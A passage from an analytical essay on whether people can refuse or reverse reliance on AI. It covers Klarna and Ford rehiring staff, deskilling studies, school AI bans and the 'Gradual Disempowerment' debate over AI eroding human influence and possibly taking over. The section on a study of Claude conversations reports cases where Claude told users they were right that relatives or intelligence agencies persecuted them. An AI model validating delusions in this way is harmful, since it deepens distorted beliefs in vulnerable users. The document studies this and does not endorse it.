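In customer service, the alternative to AI can be a person. Probably the best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. It boasted in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. It had also shrunk from 5,000 staff to 3,800 in a year, mostly by not replacing people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to get down to 2,000. In 2025 he conceded that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", according to Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas*, and Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers again.

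Many headlines treated this as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski denied it, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports him saying that AI was getting more customer service work. Klarna's later figures support him. In the third quarter of 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive (2025)). These are the company's own estimates, and they don't measure how well the assistant treats customers. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* explains that Klarna also intended the new recruits to eventually replace agents at outside firms, so some of them were taking work from other people rather than from AI.

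Klarna was still adding AI a year later. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). It has ended up with a mixture that contains more AI than before the supposed retreat.

Klarna's customers may still have regained some choice. Siemiatkowski said it was critical to make clear that there would always be a human for anyone who wanted one. If Klarna keeps that promise, a customer who hates chatbots can refuse them more easily than in 2024, even though software handles more of the work. A company can therefore become more dependent on AI while its customers become freer to avoid it.

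Ford's case looks more like a true reversal. The carmaker had handed quality checks to automated systems, and in June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because the AI hadn't performed as expected. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, quotes a Ford vice president who admitted that the company had "mistakenly" thought AI and a list of design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. Only some of the 350 were former employees, though, so Ford let go and then rehired fewer people than that. Ford also kept the AI and partly credits it for the improvement in quality.

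It is uncertain how often employers replace people with AI and then ask them back. The talent-testing company SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, and nearly one in five of the Americans said this had happened to them (SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026)). That can't be right as a share of all American workers. There are around 160 million of them, so it would mean about 30 million people, but Bussewitz's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (2026) puts the number affected by AI-related cuts in the tens of thousands. Respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or clicked through an online survey without much thought.

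TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some surveys of employers, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. A company can regret the decision without rehiring anyone, so the figure is weak evidence of how many reversed course. If it is right, about two-thirds did neither.

Taking people back can cost more than keeping them would have. In SHL's survey, 51% of returning workers said they would want a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted assurances about their future. Even so, Klarna and Ford both found people to hire within a year or two. Their reversals were costly and only partial, since neither company went back to the arrangement it had before AI.

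### When the skill has gone

Ford could correct its mistake because experienced engineers were still around. If they had all retired or forgotten how to inspect a car, money alone wouldn't have restored their expertise that summer.

The most discussed evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

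| Colonoscopies | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the centres had it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after they had it | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points. If the patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

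The last row of the table is a reason for caution. AI has helped doctors find more adenomas in many randomised trials, but here the rate with AI was lower than the rate before anyone had it. Lost skill alone could explain this only if AI failed to make up for the loss. Something else may also have changed, such as the patients or the workload. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they did not randomly assign which doctors were exposed to AI.

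Three months also seems a short time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose the skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, and paid less attention on days when it was off. That would be just as bad for the patient but probably easier to reverse. The study ended too early to show whether detection would have recovered if the centres had removed the AI for good.

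A newer experiment, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), looked at people who hadn't yet learned the skill. It asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code, so the way people use AI seems to matter. The study was small and covered a single session, but its result is unflattering to the researchers' backer, Anthropic, which sells such assistants.

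Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than people have used generative AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or noticing that an instrument had failed. Autopilots differ from generative AI, and the study didn't test retraining, but it suggests that an organisation's staff could lose judgement first while still looking competent.

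Someone who has lost a skill through disuse can probably regain it with practice, but it is harder to recover a skill that new staff never learned. If a tenth of a hospital department's staff leave each year and every replacement learns the job only with AI, 90% of the staff can still work without it after one year, 59% after five years and 21% after fifteen. This happens even if nobody forgets anything, and the department's results may look fine throughout because the AI is still in use.

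Lost skill matters more than a subscription because a manager who regrets cancelling a subscription can renew it the same day. The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel in March 2026 could do so because they had worked without Claude less than a year earlier. A team that had used Claude since 2026 and lost it in 2041 might still have Excel but nobody who knew what to look for in the data. Lost skill therefore belongs in the "slow" class, though neither the Polish study nor the programming experiment shows a profession in which nobody is left to teach the skill.

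### When the service stops

An outage takes AI away from people whether or not they are ready. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT returned errors or slow answers to many of its users for hours, after a routine update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from its network. People complained loudly online, but their complaints don't show what they lost, because someone who was annoyed for a minute may post the same complaint as someone who missed a deadline.

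Researchers have found better measures in earlier interruptions. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that less stock changed hands during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Some investors had apparently come to rely on ChatGPT to digest that news, and during outages they didn't read it themselves, or not quickly enough to trade as usual. But an investor who trades a few hours late may lose nothing, or even be better off.

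Italy provided a longer test in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks because of objections from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than learning to work without it.

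A year later, the same two economists studied more than 36,000 programmers in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* and found a different pattern. When ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, less experienced programmers there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in output, and the larger sample deserves more weight. Both studies concern the ChatGPT of 2023, which was far less capable than the agents that now write much of the code at leading AI companies, so the same block might do more damage today.

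Outages are a weak guide to premise 3. They can understate dependence, because people can put off a task for an afternoon, or overstate it, because people have no time to hire, retrain or find another tool as they would in a planned withdrawal. A hospital that wanted to measure its dependence could switch its AI off for one day each month, with extra staff on hand, and record what the doctors missed to see whether they were getting worse over a year.

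### Withdrawals that nobody reports

Failed or painful attempts to give AI up are more likely to make the news than easy ones. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic involved a war, a lawsuit and two well-known companies. A dentist in Leeds who stops paying for an AI receptionist because patients kept hanging up is unlikely to make the news. Easy withdrawals are therefore probably more common than the published record suggests.

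Surveys offer some limited evidence of companies giving up AI. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17% the year before. Many of these projects were trials that had never become part of anyone's daily work, so dropping them shows only that companies can stop early.

The sample of attempts is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out organisations that consider giving up AI, find that it would be ruinous and never try. The most dependent organisations may therefore be the least likely to appear in it.

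Adoption figures don't show how many people give AI up, because they record only the net change in users. If 10% of adults start using AI in a year and 8% stop, the share of users rises by two points, just as it would if 2% had started and nobody had stopped. In the first case, quitting is common and apparently bearable. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to survey the same people twice and ask those who had stopped what they now do instead.

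## The argument that reliance on AI removes human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their combined influence over the economy, politics and culture without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI system trying to seize power. People would hand over one job and one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until humans could no longer command resources or affect what happens, and couldn't get that power back. Klarna's customers can still ask for a person, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. People could keep options like these and still lose their combined influence, which no single customer or employee can protect.

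The paper makes six claims, which come down to four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
2. AI removes that need.
3. Competition rewards whoever replaces people with AI.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse, so no one of the three can repair the others.

### Why institutions look after people

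People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need their work and spending. A carmaker, for example, needs people to build its cars and people with wages to buy them, so it can't prosper for long in a country where everyone is destitute. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Pay for work makes up about 60%, a share that has hardly changed in a century.

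Governments also need people. The paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictator has to staff the secret police with people who might refuse an order. In culture, beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

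When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that the law can protect people who have little power. Any one person is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it, because society upholds their rights. Retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and state support. He argued that humans could do the same in an economy run mostly by AI, as long as they still owned land and companies.

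Another commenter, Ian Turner, doubted that human laws could bind AI systems much cleverer than people, and asked whether chimpanzees could have kept humans out of their habitat by passing a law. Turner added that if AI invested better than people, it would eventually own nearly everything.

Retired people are also a weaker example than they seem. They vote, their children would object if the state abandoned them, and workers protect pensions partly because they expect to need them. No society has yet existed in which almost everyone is retired and machines do the work of taxpayers, police and judges. The treatment of today's pensioners therefore can't establish that the law would hold in such a society, though Barnett may be right that it would.

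Barnett also questioned whether losing influence would be so bad. English aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but they didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Kulveit and colleagues accept that something similar could happen with AI. They call it relative disempowerment if people stay rich but have little say, and absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet even their basic needs. They would consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards what it cares about. Barnett cares more about how well everyone lives, possibly including the AI systems. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

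### Replacing people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does the sums, but a person still decides which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eventually make such decisions too, so the new jobs would also go to AI. Their claim concerns AI far more capable than what most offices use today. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected most American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, even if AI advanced rapidly. If the economists are right, employers and governments will need people for decades.

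Firms that insist on human approval may lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning skills before AI has mastered them. A school leaver who expects software to translate contracts in ten years is unlikely to spend five years studying Japanese. Translators then become scarce, and law firms have another reason to use AI even if it hasn't improved. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software.

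Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that people would stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. If AI systems own nothing, all the income goes to the humans who own them, and if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those at more than 50%. Competition doesn't obviously require AI to own anything, because an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and keep it all. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to end up with a small number of people. If engineers learn to make AI reliably do what people intend, Davidson guesses that a future in which every human loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

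The two outcomes might feel much alike to most people. Someone with no wage and no shares would be dependent whether a machine or a billionaire held power. But taxes, competition law and wider ownership could do a lot if the danger is a few rich humans, and less if the owners themselves no longer control what their companies do.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power doesn't always bring real power. The British tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name. It descends from customs collectors of around the 13th century, when the monarch had a good deal of say over how the money was spent, but today he has almost none. Kulveit expects institutions to build AI that serves the institution, so the people nominally in charge might end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally instead, the country would be turning into a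 dictatorship, and Kulveit thinks both citizens and the state would fight that.

Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew of those executions. On this reading, the precedent looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the others. This is a good objection, because the history shows that an office can survive after losing its power but gives little support to the idea that rulers would fail to notice they were losing it.

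Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if honest AI could warn them. In the discussion that followed, one of the paper's authors answered that they might fail to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating. Some might even accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Both are possible, but nobody has estimated how likely these reasons are to outweigh the leaders' wish to stay in charge.

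### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from company profits. It is considering a law that would give data centres first claim on electricity. Homes and workshops would have power cuts, which would reduce revenue from wages by 10%, but AI companies would do better, which would raise revenue from profits by 2%. The table shows the law's effect on the budget now and after AI has replaced most workers, when wages bring in 15 units and profits 85.

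| | Most people work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 15 |
| Revenue from profits | 20 | 85 |
| Change in wage revenue under the law | −8 | −1.5 |
| Change in profit revenue under the law | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Effect on the budget | −7.6 | +0.2 |

A finance minister who considered only revenue would oppose the law in the first case and support it in the second, even if the minister were no greedier and no AI system wanted anything.

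Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on their citizens and can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Citizens also take less part in politics where they pay no tax. This is only a tendency. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a healthy democracy, though it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily.

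Voters are the obvious obstacle, because a government that left homes without power could lose the next election even with a healthy budget. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and even interpret laws. An AI-run police force could also predict protests and break them up early, without human officers who might refuse orders. But a government would have to choose to build such a force, and voters could reject that choice while their votes still counted.

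A well-meaning government could tax the AI companies and pay every adult an income. That would relieve poverty, but the state would be supporting its citizens rather than being supported by them, and it could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic power would depend on the state alone to treat them well.

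Davidson suggests giving each citizen a sum from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. A sum of $250,000 earning 4% a year after inflation would give each person $10,000 a year without another vote in parliament. But Kulveit pointed out that property rights also depend on the state. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today, when people already rely completely on the state to protect their property. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone with no other income might starve. The fund would probably reduce this danger, though not remove it, because people are more likely to notice the state seizing everyone's savings than letting a benefit fall behind prices.

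### Can one domain repair another?

If AI weakened people's position in the economy, they might try to restore it through politics or culture, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic power can shape both. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could likewise lobby against limits on it and pay for advertising that makes the replacement seem natural.

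Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, which serve people tolerably well today, wouldn't keep one another on course. The paper's answer is that the links between them are neutral. Money can pay for a hospital or for a campaign to close it. But if the links are neutral, they don't show that things will get worse. A loss in one domain can spread to the others, but whether it does depends on how large the loss is and how people respond.

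*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) argues that gradual scenarios mostly leave out the public's response and treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that increases the risk but not feedback that would slow it. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy to lead to different results from those in the United States, which would make what the paper calls "global and permanent" disempowerment less likely.

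This criticism makes it hard to believe that people would steadily lose power without interruption, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the point about different countries. They warn that if some countries hold AI back to protect their citizens' influence and others don't, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least power. Neither side estimates how often resistance succeeds.

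Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is fixed either. They propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. They also believe that nobody yet has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

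Davidson is more hopeful about AI that works for its user, and thinks many problems of oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI to represent their political interests. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could contest an eviction, and a village could find the one damaging clause in a 900-page planning document. But the landlord and the developer would have AI too, and probably more of it. Loyal advisers can't remove conflicts between the people they serve. If ten fishing towns each have an AI adviser, each adviser may be right to recommend catching as much as possible before the other towns do, and the fish will run out unless the towns strike a deal. AI might make such deals easier to negotiate, but nobody has tested that at this scale.

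### How beliefs could harden

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way people could lose influence over culture. Lock-in here means that a belief becomes dominant and stays dominant, rather than that customers find it too expensive to switch products. AI companies train chatbots on what people write and prefer. The chatbots repeat those views to users, who mistake the repetition for proof and become more confident in them. The companies then train the next version on what those users write and prefer.

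In their mathematical model, each person tries to estimate some unknown quantity from imperfect observations. An AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result to them all, and each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own view. The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of agents, including the AI, so there are N − 1 people. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's view, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

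With 100 people and one AI, N is 101. If trust is 0.1 each way, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If the AI becomes one unit more confident for no good reason, each person who learns from it becomes a tenth of a unit more confident. The AI then learns from all 100 people and adopts a tenth of each person's increase, which adds up to one unit again.

| Trust each way | Left of the original unit after one round trip | After ten round trips | Where the group ends up |
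|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | At the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | At the truth, but overconfident along the way |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | At a false belief |

People keep making new observations in all three cases. But above the threshold, the echo multiplies while new evidence only adds up, so early mistakes eventually outweigh the new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition. With a million users, trust of 0.001 in each direction would reach the threshold. But they acknowledge that people and AI may trust each individual less as the group grows. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1 divided by the number of people, and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. So the danger depends heavily on how companies use their customers'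 data. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would pull beliefs back towards the truth.

The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI language model, each playing a person, and another copy playing a trusted authority that learned from them. The simulated people started with opinions from an online debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline would benefit the young. On all four, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can harden opinions among language models told to consult and trust an authority. The result may not carry over to real people, who also hear from friends, read the news and lose interest.

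Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in a public collection of about 840,000 conversations between some 167,000 people and OpenAI's models, recorded on another website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. The trend did turn downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

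They describe this as early evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. The evidence is also indirect, because a narrower range of ideas in people's questions to a chatbot doesn't mean that their beliefs have narrowed, let alone that they are false.

### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether AI interferes with people's judgement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude sort and rate them.

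They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Since one conversation seldom shows what someone did next, they mostly rated the potential for such harm. They counted actual harm only when the user gave a sign of it, such as by expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
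|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The second row also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so it isn't a share of the first. In the worst cases, Claude told users that they were right to think relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages in full, and some later regretted sending them.

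These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Rates also vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users submitting ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its AI to win approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. However, some people may sincerely want to be told what to do.

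The true rate of harm could well be higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never go back and tell it. The ratings are also imprecise. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't measure gradual disempowerment, because how well people reason doesn't determine whether they have power, such as a vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. If people working with AI outcompete people working without it, but their work reflects the AI's judgement more than their own, the economy and culture could drift away from what people value before AI replaces anyone.

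Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures of the collective loss, such as the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, the share of popular culture that humans create, and AI's role in writing laws. Of their measures, the share of output that goes to workers has the longest record. If it is still near 60% in the late 2030s, after years of heavy AI use, premise 2 will look doubtful. A steep fall would support the premise, though the money might be going to human shareholders, as Davidson expects.

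### Losing influence without using AI

The retired teacher who doesn't want a chatbot could get everything she asks for: a staffed counter at her bank, a doctor who answers the phone, a mobile without AI features and a legal right to a human reviewer for every decision about her. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, she could still lose influence, because her government would no longer need the taxes of people like her former pupils, and her vote would decide less than it used to. She couldn't prevent this by refusing AI, since the change would come from what companies and governments did.

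Using AI wouldn't have preserved her influence either. Her neighbour who has talked to ChatGPT every day since 2022 also has one vote, and he would have lost his wages too. Shares in an AI company might have given him some influence, but he could have bought those without using a chatbot. So the argument supports the fear behind Vivancos's essay, that people could permanently lose their say, but not his view that they lose it by being slow to accept AI.

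The argument also changes which kind of reliance has to be irreversible. Even if every worker in the country could stop using AI tomorrow, the government might still be unable to pay for its hospitals without the tax on AI profits.

The remaining dispute is about timing. Davidson thinks people can leave much of this problem until later, because a gradual loss gives them time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then the usual means of correcting mistakes will have stopped working. Both could be right, because people will probably understand the problem better with time, but strikes become less effective as employers find they can manage without the strikers.

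## Whether collective decisions can keep refusal possible

In 2026 people can still strike and vote, though Kulveit and colleagues fear that both may one day lose their force. Premise 4 is that whoever waits loses any say in how AI spreads. Parents, customers, legislators and employees of AI companies have all recently tried to restrict AI or slow it down, and their results are some of the best evidence on whether the premise is true.

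### Technological determinism

Premise 4 draws on the older idea of technological determinism, which Devlin (2026) defines in *Down with AI doom* as the view that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. Devlin, who led the British study of pushback against AI, objects that this view hides people's decisions and the power behind them, so that a choice looks inevitable. For example, "AI is changing banking" leaves out the manager at a particular bank who compared the cost of a telephone team with the cost of a chatbot and chose the chatbot.

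The objection shows that people are deciding, but they may have little room to decide otherwise. If every rival bank has closed its telephone line, a manager who keeps one open has to explain the extra cost to shareholders. So although determinism is wrong about what causes the change, it may still be roughly right about the outcome unless somebody changes the conditions that all the banks face.

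Telling people they have no choice can also help make it true. Suppose 500 of a bank's customers prefer the counter, and the bank will keep it open if at least 400 use it. If 150 of them hear that counters will soon close and switch to the app so they aren't caught out, only 350 are left and the bank closes the counter. The forecast came true only because people believed it. This could matter a good deal for AI, since 70% of British adults already think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid. Such forecasts can also backfire. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, cited the industry's talk of inevitability when he announced a ban on AI for younger pupils.

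Some people dislike AI as much as Devlin's respondents but think refusing it is hopeless. Alice Cecile, a programmer and former ecologist, regards AI as an unfolding disaster, but argues in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026) that people cannot uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it. Cecile thinks bans and boycotts might help, but that they won't work.

The usual reason for thinking so is competition. A company or country that stops developing AI leaves the field to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, like Hila's two consultants.

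This is a strong argument against trying to end AI, but people who only want to be able to refuse it need much less. A vegetarian needs a canteen that serves something without meat, even if every butcher stays open. Cecile seems to leave room for this by writing that people must adapt to AI even if they don't need to adopt it. That leaves the question of what it takes to keep alternatives to AI available.

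### How the Amish refuse together

The Amish are a Christian group of about 400,000 people, nearly all of them in the United States, known for driving horse-drawn buggies. *The Amish* (2013), by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt, describes a community that accepts some technologies and rejects others. Each congregation of a few dozen families has its own rules, which members affirm twice a year before communion. Many congregations let members ride in a car but not own one, or use a telephone in a shed by the lane but not in the house. The Amish worry less about the machine than about what it would do to the community. If members owned cars, they could move miles apart and would see less of each other.

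If one ordinary American gave up driving, they might lose their job and most of their social life. An Amish family loses far less, because its relatives, church and school are close enough to reach by buggy, and many Amish people work at home or nearby. If a barn burns down, the neighbours rebuild it, so the family can also do without commercial insurance.

Arthur's model shows why the neighbours matter so much. Suppose the woman who prefers life without AI by 10 units, and gains 0.5 for each person who chooses as she does, deals with 60 users and 30 refusers. Using AI is then worth 30 to her and refusing is worth 25, so she uses it. If she lives among the same 30 refusers but deals with only ten users, refusing is still worth 25 and using AI is worth only 5, so she refuses, even though the number of users in the rest of the country hasn't changed.

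To do this, the community limits its members' freedom. A baptised member who buys a car can be expelled and shunned. Members who dislike the rules may therefore find adopting a technology as hard as other Americans find refusing one.

The Amish also rely on people who made the opposite choice. Neighbours with cars drive them on long trips, hospitals treat them, and customers elsewhere buy their furniture. They depend on legal exemptions too. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade, and Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security. If a hospital uses AI to read an X-ray, an Amish patient is exposed to it like anyone else. The community can protect its members' choice about using AI and has a say over its own terms, but it can't do much about exposure.

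Few people who object to chatbots could copy this arrangement, because they live scattered among users and have no congregation to decide for them. A school district is a closer match, since one authority makes the rules for a large group of children who would otherwise compete with each other.

### Schools without chatbots

The two largest school districts in the United States barred most student use of generative AI in the same week of September 2026. New York's moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most are about 13, according to New York City's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). These children make up two-thirds of the city's pupils. Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas (2026) report in *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* that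 Los Angeles's restrictions cover students of every age, an estimated 378,000. Students there could previously use approved tools from age 13 if they had taken a digital citizenship course, according to K-12 Dive.

New York's "ban" is only partial. Up to 50,000 high school students can join trials of five AI tools under a trained teacher, in most cases for no more than 20 minutes at a time. One of the tools, which helps with close reading, is limited to 15 minutes a week. Children with disabilities, pupils learning English and students in career programmes such as computer science can get exceptions. Teachers may also plan lessons with AI, so children who aren't allowed to use a chatbot may still be given worksheets written by one.

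Enforcing the rules is awkward. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes Victor Lee of Stanford University, who doubts that a school can simply switch off generative AI. Slide-making programs, translation tools and predictive text now contain it. Los Angeles told students not to interact with Google's AI summaries, but a student may already have read the answer. Lee thinks that in practice the districts mean to block chatbots and tools that do the homework. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI in schools, rejects the claim that nobody should try to ban AI because it is in everything, calling it a "lazy argument".

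Clancy is right that a partial ban can be worth having. Parents in the subscription experiment felt pressure to keep up with other families, and a district-wide rule can relieve that pressure when one family's refusal can't. But the Los Angeles rule covers school-issued devices, according to News From The States' *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026). A student with her own laptop can still have ChatGPT write an essay at home and get a better mark than a classmate who wrote one unaided. To remove that advantage, teachers would have to base marks on work they can watch students do.

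The bans protect children from having to use AI in class, but they also override families who want their children to use it. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University supports restrictions but would rather leave them to individual schools or communities, because families in such large districts disagree. Jones also hopes that the moratoriums will lead to safer products. New York has some power to bring that about, since it is reviewing all the technology in its schools and will bar whatever it doesn't consider essential to learning. Companies that might ignore one worried father would be reluctant to lose a district with 900,000 pupils as a customer.

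A group of students, parents, teachers, union partners and experts will assess New York's moratorium and recommend what to do next. They may struggle to tell whether it improved learning, because the city stopped students' use of AI in all the younger grades at once, leaving no similar New York classes for comparison. The city could have learned more by letting some randomly chosen schools continue.

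Whatever the report finds, these bans are hard to reconcile with premise 4. They grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools, and those parents gained influence by objecting to AI. New York is hesitating as a matter of policy and using the year to decide the terms. Bans are spreading. According to Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026), districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington also have them, and Chicago could follow.

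### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers can also act together without a mayor. The best-known consumer campaign against an AI company, QuitGPT, began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to a group supporting Donald Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. By 2 March the campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) explains that this figure included people who had only shared a message about the campaign.

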